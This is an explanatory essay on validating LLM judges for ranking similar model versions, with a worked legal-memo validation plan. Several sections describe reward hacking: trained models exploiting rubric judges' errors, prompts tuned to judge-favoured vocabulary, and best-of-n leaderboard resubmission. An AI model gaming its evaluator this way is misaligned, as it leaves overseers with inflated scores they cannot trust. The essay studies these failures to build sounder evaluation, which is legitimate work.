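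On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had risen to 72 percent and Claude's had fallen to about 28, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in strictness can't explain this, because it would move one curve up or down without making the two diverge. They are right, though they acknowledge that Claude's errors could also have changed as the answers changed. On medical questions, the later gains in GPT-4o-mini's score were mostly useless, since Claude's score fell by only about 3 points. On science questions, further training was clearly harmful if Claude's scores are roughly right.

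In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge with a strong one, using a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. At each checkpoint, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge newly credited and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
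|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19 to 28% throughout |

The last two columns can't be compared directly, because one covers all criteria and the other covers only those whose verdict had just changed. Random errors would also be concentrated among changed verdicts, but they wouldn't make the error rate among them climb during training, as it did with GPT-4o-mini. The 83 percent agreement rate on the untrained model's answers didn't indicate that most of the judge's new credits would eventually be wrong.

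Both judges made similar kinds of errors. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, counted content that the answer only implied, or accepted a match on the general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weaker one.

Running three judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning signal that needs no judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the panel's scores improved, and the two correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

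### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them.

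On 7-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6 percent depended on claims being true or on avoiding something undesirable. The company's rubric could have the same problem. A memo with the right deadline, the controlling case and a clear recommendation would get full marks even if it contained several false statements about the law.

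The judgments without a rubric may not have been the better ones. The trained model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, rose throughout training with the stronger judge. But those criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include, and no physicians compared the answers as a whole.

### Predicting which weakness training will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. They trained a small model on math problems with judges that compare answers with a reference solution, and studied 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer that such judges sometimes accept. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit one judge in all three runs, even though that judge was 97.9 percent accurate on the model's ordinary answers. It learned to exploit a less accurate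 judge (93.3 percent) in only one of three runs.

To predict which weakness the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often it already produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts that kind. Suppose one kind makes up 1 in 1,000 answers and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, while another makes up 1 in 50 and the judge accepts it 30 percent of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the first kind is rewarded about 0.2 times per step and the second about 1.5 times. The model would exploit the second kind first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

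In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, this product identified the first weakness. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six runs, and the model's habits alone in two. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were correct.

However, the model almost never produced such answers naturally, so in most runs the investigators first taught it to by training it on examples. Without those examples, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The prediction also covers only the first weakness, and in several runs another later replaced it. Still, the experiment shows why a known-groups test is uninformative here. The groups may contain none of the bad answers that the model will produce during training, and the test doesn't measure how often the model produces them.

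Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a bad answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its batch to earn a reward. Training then reinforces that answer strongly.

### Tuning prompts and resubmitting to leaderboards

A company can optimize against a judge without training a model, by repeatedly rewriting its system's instructions and keeping the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of doing this with systems that review contracts and code. In one case, new instructions made the system's explanations use vocabulary the judge favored. Its reasoning score rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but it got no better at identifying defects.

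The same thing can happen when a company tunes the judge itself to match human scores. Wahi adjusted a judge's instructions until its ratings of code quality exactly matched the reference scores for 80 percent of a 15-item tuning set. With the same instructions, the judge matched 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. If the 15 were among the 54 and the judge's ratings of them stayed the same, it matched 12 of those 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent.

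Part of this drop may come from the reference scores. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 items, and a language model that Wahi had calibrated to the engineers scored the rest. Choosing instructions on so few items would also tend to produce a drop. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of the instructions that each match people half the time. If their errors are independent, the best version will match on about 74 percent of 15 items by luck alone. Real versions make many of the same errors, which would reduce this effect.

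Submitting repeatedly to a leaderboard and publishing only the best result is another form of best-of-n selection. Suppose the leaderboard reports win rates over 500 prompts, and a company submits 16 versions of a model, each with a true win rate of 50 percent. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the published rate would average 53.9 percent. A competitor with a true rate of 52 percent that submitted once would usually rank lower. Using the same prompts for every submission would make the errors less independent and the advantage smaller.

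Keeping some cases out of tuning helps detect this kind of luck. In one of Wahi's contract reviews, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, so the gain wasn't just memorization. But a language model judged both sets. If the new instructions had simply produced a style that the judge passes more often, both pass rates could have risen just as much.

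### Hardening the rubric

A defender of these methods could reply that a judge's weaknesses should be found and fixed first. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that does this for rubrics. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, and a separate check confirms the fault. The system then revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and repeats the process for up to seven rounds. For example, the first rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric caught the mistake.

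On nine sets of paired answers, a judge using these rubrics chose the better answer 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the system only listed possible faults instead of writing actual bad answers.

This is good evidence that the repaired rubrics are better, but weaker evidence that they withstand optimization. The pairs came from existing benchmarks, so no one had optimized those answers against the new rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models with the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. But another language model judge, GPT-4.1, scored those results, and some margins were small. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B trained with RubricArmor had a win rate of 42.4 percent, against 42.2 percent for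 the next-best method. RubricArmor kept its lead when the benchmarks controlled for length or style, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues call "indirect evidence" that it reduces reward hacking. Final scores also don't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

In the main experiments, the same language model wrote the attacks, confirmed the faults and repaired the rubric. A fault that this model doesn't detect would therefore remain after every round. According to the paper, errors in confirming faults can also end up in the revised rubric.

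Other attempts to harden judges have helped but not solved the problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues removed a random half of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion was always worth points. The stronger judge's science score then fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair in four runs by blocking one kind of bad answer, and training exploited a different kind in each. A company that repairs its judge therefore needs to validate it again on outputs optimized against the repaired version.

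Some judges did hold up. One that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted each of the 14 kinds of bad answer on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and it was never exploited in six training runs. However, that judge only had to compare the answer to a math problem with a known solution. A legal memo usually has no such solution, and the company can't list in advance every way a memo might be bad.

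## Tests that can support close ranking and optimization

The company wants to claim that its judge can rank versions A and B, and that the judge's scores will still reflect memo quality once the company uses them to select memos or train the model that writes them. A judge could easily pass the known-groups test even if both claims were false. To support the claims, the company needs tests that such a judge would probably fail.

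| Claim about the judge | Result that would count against it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to quality and little else | Verdicts stay the same after harmful edits, or change after harmless ones | Small edits in both directions |
| It can order close competitors | Agreement with blind readers falls to chance when the gap is small | Blind comparisons, reported by size of gap |
| It treats both versions alike | Its gap between the versions differs from the readers' gap | Matched comparisons and calibration |
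| Its scores survive optimization | Scores keep rising while readers stop seeing improvement | New readings during optimization |

### Small edits in both directions

An investigator can make one small edit to a piece of work and have the judge assess both versions. The verdict should change if the edit affects quality and stay the same if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of edit to test the same judges, which had to decide whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports.

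Some harmful edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made a claim more confident, such as by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed only the formatting, formality or order of clauses. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from other families.

Three people then labeled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 harmful edits and 96 harmless ones. Each language model judge graded the sentences on a scale, and Chen and colleagues converted its grades into verdicts with a cutoff that kept at least 90 percent of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits.

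| Judge | Unchanged after harmless edits | Changed after harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% |

Neither column is enough by itself. A judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would score 100 percent in the first column and 0 in the second, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would score the reverse. Averaging the columns doesn't help, because both useless judges would get 50.

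The first column also shows how many of the changes in the second could be noise. Haiku changed its verdict after 8.3 percent of harmless edits, so random changes can explain only a small part of the 56.1 percent in the second column. This check is useful because Haiku repeated its grade only 41 percent of the time when asked to grade the same sentence again.

The experiment covers one narrow construct, and none of the seven judges was a frontier model, so today's best judges may do much better. The 94.5 percent also doesn't cover length, since Chen and colleagues had to drop both kinds of lengthening edit. A judge's grade can also fall in response to an edit without crossing the cutoff, which leaves its verdict unchanged. A company that ranks systems by average score should therefore measure how far the score moves. It should also check the direction, because Chen and colleagues count any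 change of verdict as sensitivity, even a change for the better after a harmful edit.

They predict that combining several judges would make verdicts more stable without making them more sensitive, but they had not tested this.

### Faults that judges catch at different rates

The rate averaged 31.9 percent but varied widely by kind of fault. Judges changed their verdicts after 44.5 percent of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as by changing "some" to "all", but after only 21.0 percent of edits that removed a hedge.

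These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose version A overstates a quantifier in 20 percent of its memos, version B drops a necessary hedge in 30 percent, and the two faults are equally serious. A judge with these average rates would catch the fault in 8.9 percent of A's memos and 6.3 percent of B's, so B would rank higher even though it makes more mistakes.

The company should therefore report the judge's sensitivity separately for each fault that is common in A's and B's memos. It should also plant the same faults in both versions' memos, because the judge may catch them more often in one version's style.

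### How JudgmentBench ordered its legal work

Small edits don't test whether a judge can weigh strengths against weaknesses. If A's memos are more thorough and B's are clearer, someone has to read both and decide which are better. To find out how small a difference in quality the judge can reliably detect, the company also needs pairs with gaps of different sizes. It could make a graded series by adding one, two or four minor faults to copies of a memo and having lawyers confirm the order.

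In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer each of 30 legal tasks at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions varied six qualities together, including precision, completeness and nuance. Fifty-one practicing lawyers then either scored the answers with an expert's rubric or chose between pairs of them.

The order of the three levels comes from the prompts, not from a blind ranking by experts. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience looked at several ways of creating differences in quality and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. This reasonably supports the order on average, but it doesn't establish which answer is better in any particular pair. Validating GPT-5.4 as a judge against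 this order would also be partly circular, because GPT-5.4 helped to confirm it.

When lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. When they scored answers with rubrics, the higher-level answer got the higher score in only 54.2 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes per choice and 4.7 minutes per rubric score. The rubrics seem to have been too coarse, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

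Adding more readers improved the ranking only when it was based on their choices, not their rubric scores. When Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task, the order of the levels based on choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rubric scores. A company that wants human judgments of close competitors should therefore probably ask for comparisons instead of rubric totals.

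### Reversing which answer is longer

The answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3 percent of the pairs that lawyers compared. A program that always picked the answer with more words would therefore have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues left the excellent answer unchanged in 300 pairs and had the model rewrite the other answer to be longer. When the same lawyers compared the pairs again, the share in which they preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3 percent to 43.7 percent.

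Let L be the part of the excellent answers' advantage that depends on being longer, and Q the rest, both in percentage points. If the rewriting reversed L and left Q alone, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. With equal lengths, lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer about 57 percent of the time. Roughly two-thirds of its original advantage went with length, though the estimate is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the remaining third runs from 6 to 56 percent.

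The rewritten answers may have been better, so the lawyers weren't necessarily biased. But blind human readings need the same controls for surface features as a judge's scores. Otherwise, if the readers and the judge both favor longer answers, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

### Accuracy by size of gap

A single agreement rate can also hide failures on close pairs. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which evaluates memory systems for scientific work, compared a Gemini judge's choices with those of people who didn't know which system had produced each answer. The study left out pairs that people called ties and grouped the rest by the difference between the judge's two scores on a 10-point scale.

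| Difference in the judge's scores | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 11 of 22 |
| 2 to 4 points | 9 of 10 |
| 4 points or more | 29 of 29 |

Overall agreement is 80 percent, but the judge did no better than chance on the closest pairs. With only 22 such pairs, its true agreement rate on them could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent.

The paper concludes that a one-point difference shouldn't count as a real difference in ranking. This is sensible for a single pair of answers, but it would be too strict for an unbiased judge's average over thousands of tasks.

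Grouping pairs by the judge's own scores shows when to trust an individual verdict. The company should also group them by the size of the gap in lawyers' ratings, to test whether the judge can pick the better memo when the two really are close. This test includes close pairs where the judge confidently picks the wrong memo.

### Letting raters give more than one answer

How raters record their ratings can change which judge looks best. Most validation studies make raters choose one answer, even when they think two are reasonable.

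Suppose lawyers label memos as acceptable or unacceptable. For 60 percent of the memos, only one label is reasonable, and for the other 40 percent both are. When they have to choose, the lawyers call all the unclear memos unacceptable. One judge labels every clear memo correctly but calls the unclear ones acceptable, so it agrees with the lawyers 60 percent of the time. Another judge gets only 80 percent of the clear memos right but calls all the unclear ones unacceptable. Its agreement rate is

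0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 88 percent.

The company would choose the second judge, although that judge made all of the real mistakes.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared this usual method with one that accounts for every answer a rater would find reasonable. When five commercial models rated toxicity, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by the other method.

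That figure comes from one task in an early version of the work. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 tasks and nine models, and reports that the usual method chose judges that performed up to 31 percent worse. The typical loss is presumably smaller. But close competitors will probably produce many pairs in which a lawyer could reasonably prefer either memo, so the company should let its lawyers indicate when that is the case.

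### Matching the memos and correcting the judge

Before lawyers read the memos, the company can put A's and B's into the same template and balance the pairs so that each version's memo is longer about half the time. RM-Bench balanced style in a similar way. Because these changes may remove real advantages, such as helpful formatting, the company should also report results for the original memos.

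Matching removes only the differences the company thought of. To measure the judge's remaining bias directly, the company can have lawyers read some of the memos the judge scores. Asjad recommends comparing both the judge's rankings and the gaps between its scores with people's, because a rank correlation can't reveal that a judge exaggerates a difference. The company has to do this for each judge and each pair of versions, since the bias could change.

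For each task, let H be the lawyers' score for A's memo minus their score for B's, and let D be the same difference in the judge's scores. Lawyers and the judge both score n randomly chosen tasks, and the judge alone scores N more. The company can estimate A's true lead as

lead = (average H on the n tasks) + w × (average D on the N tasks − average D on the n tasks).

If the judge gives each of B's memos an extra half point, both averages of D fall by half a point and the bias cancels. The remaining difference between the averages corrects for chance in which tasks the lawyers read. Guerdan and colleagues note that evaluators increasingly use such methods, called prediction-powered inference, and warn that the methods inherit any problems in how people gave their ratings.

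The best weight, w, depends on the correlation r between H and D. If H and D have the same standard deviation σ, w should be about r, and the variance of the estimate is then

σ² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N].

The table gives the number of tasks that lawyers must read for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2, assuming a σ of 1.41 and 5,000 tasks scored by the judge alone.

| Correlation between lawyers and judge | Tasks lawyers must read |
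|---|---|
| 0 | about 390 |
| 0.3 | about 360 |
| 0.5 | about 300 |
| 0.8 | about 150 |
| 0.9 | about 80 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.5 saves less than a quarter of the lawyers' work. The relevant correlation is also harder to achieve than the one most studies report, because it measures how closely the judge and the lawyers agree about which tasks A did better on and by how much. The ability to tell excellent memos from terrible ones does not count toward it.

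### New readings during optimization

Calibration on ordinary memos doesn't carry over to memos that the company has optimized against the judge. The company therefore needs lawyers to read samples of the optimized memos as it produces them.

If the company uses the judge to keep the highest-scoring of several drafts, it can test this by having lawyers compare the winning draft on each task with one chosen at random from the same batch. The company repeats this with batches of 4, 16 and 64 drafts. If lawyers prefer the winner to a random draft 60 percent of the time with batches of 16 but only 52 percent with batches of 64, and there are enough comparisons to be sure that the drop isn't noise, the company should stop at 16.

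If the company trains the model, it needs to write down a stopping rule before training starts. For example, it could save a copy of the model at regular intervals and have lawyers compare 200 memos by the new copy with memos by the last accepted copy. It would accept the new copy and continue training only if the lawyers preferred the new memos in at least 53 percent of pairs.

| True preference for the new copy | Chance that training continues |
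|---|---|
| 56% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 44% | under 1% |

If quality has stopped improving, training has less than a 1 percent chance of passing three more checks in a row. The rule will sometimes stop training while the model is still improving slowly, so the company should leave enough time between checks for a worthwhile gain to accumulate.

If the company picks whichever of several copies the lawyers rated highest, luck will inflate that copy's rating, as it does with repeated leaderboard submissions. The company should therefore confirm its choice on new tasks.

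Optimization can also exploit the lawyers' weaknesses. The legal comparisons in *JudgmentBench* suggest that readers who spend two minutes on each pair might prefer a model trained to write longer memos. Objective checks reduce this risk. A program can verify that cited cases exist and that a filing deadline follows from the dates in the file, though it can't verify that the strategy is sound.

### A business benchmark with a modest claim

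A company that can't run all these tests can still make a smaller claim. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 questions from business school cases and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the answers with rubrics based on the instructors' solutions.

To validate the judge's scores, three people who had graded business students wrote their own rubrics and graded answers before seeing the judge's results. On the ten answers that all three graded, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores are "directionally consistent with expert judgment" and suitable for measuring relative progress.

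That claim is about as strong as the evidence supports. With ten answers, a 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.87, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence even for this conclusion. But the graders also rated 96 percent of the judge's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and the main result concerns a wide gap between GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 63.9 percent, and GPT-5.4, which was released about two years later and scored 87.2 percent.

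Patel and colleagues also had two other judges grade the answers from three current models. All three judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but they gave identical rankings on only 35 percent of individual questions. The researchers sensibly put little weight on Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.2-point lead over GPT-5.4, since the confidence intervals overlapped.

They go a little further with Claude Fable 5, which scored 88.0 percent to Sonnet 4.6's 88.4, and provisionally conclude that optimizing a model for software engineering doesn't necessarily improve its business analysis. This may be right, but the scores would also be nearly equal if Fable 5's answers were better in ways that the rubrics don't cover. To claim that two systems are equally good, investigators need evidence that the judge would have detected a difference.

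### Cost and the limits of experts

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent 242 hours on their readings, which Yang and colleagues value at \$48,500, using \$1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and \$125 for the others. At 1.9 minutes each, 200 comparisons would take about 6 hours and cost about \$800 at the lower rate. If each comparison took an hour, as in GDPval, the 200 would cost \$25,000 at that rate. The two-minute comparisons are probably worse, since a lawyer can't check many citations in that time.

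Experts can also be wrong about what to look for. FinProBench's role-level rubric avoids relying on one person's document, but it still rewards whatever practitioners usually do. Outcomes can also be a poor measure of quality, since a strong legal brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, as Yang and colleagues point out.

This problem gets worse as models become better than the available experts. If A and B both write better memos than the company's lawyers, the lawyers may be unable to tell which is better, or may prefer the one that resembles their own work. But a lawyer can often confirm that a specific edit made a memo worse without being able to write the memo, so the edit tests stay useful for longer than overall comparisons do. Lawyers can also investigate the cases where they disagree with the judge, taking more time and considering both memos' arguments. The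 physicists in TheoPhysEval found the errors in their own solutions this way.

Even with these methods, the company can't validate a judge's ranking of two memos if no one can establish which is better. It can still say that the judge catches particular faults at particular rates.

### A validation plan for two similar versions

Here is how the company could validate a judge for choosing between A and B, assuming that 0.2 is the smallest gap worth acting on.

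1. **Write down the claim and what would refute it.** The claim is that the judge, after correction, can identify the better version on the company's usual tasks if the gap is at least 0.2. The company sets its pass marks before anyone reads a memo. Han and Kim did this in their study of chatbot rankings. They set a threshold of 0.6 for the typical judge's chance-corrected agreement with voters, and the result was 0.22.

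2. **Test the judge with small edits.** The company plants common faults in 100 memos from each version and makes harmless edits to 100 others, including changes in length. Three lawyers confirm the effect of each edit. The judge fails if it misses more than half the faults, if it catches them 20 points more often in one version's memos, or if harmless edits often change its scores.

3. **Run a pilot.** Lawyers score both versions' memos on 100 random tasks, without knowing which version wrote which. They also say when either memo could reasonably be preferred. The company calculates the correlation between the lawyers' and the judge's differences. If it is near zero, the judge saves no work, and the company should rely on lawyers alone.

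4. **Collect the main readings.** Suppose the correlation is 0.5. Lawyers then need to read about 300 new tasks, while the judge scores those and 5,000 more.

5. **Correct the judge's result.** Suppose the judge puts B ahead by 0.30 on the 5,000 tasks and by 0.32 on the 300. On those same 300, the lawyers put A ahead by 0.18. With a weight of 0.5, A's estimated lead is

   0.18 + 0.5 × (−0.30 + 0.32) = 0.19,

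   with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.33.

6. **Check the result and decide.** The company repeats the calculation on pairs matched for length and format. If A still leads, it chooses A. If the interval had included zero, it would have had to report that the test couldn't separate the versions.

In this example, the judge alone would have picked the wrong version, and its confidence interval would have been narrow. Most of the evidence came from the lawyers, and using the judge reduced the number of tasks they had to read from about 390 to 300.

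The correction applies only to this judge and these two versions. If the company updates A without changing its underlying model or style, a smaller sample of readings may be enough to check that the bias has not changed. If the company starts using the judge to choose among drafts or to train the next version, it also needs lawyers to read the optimized memos.
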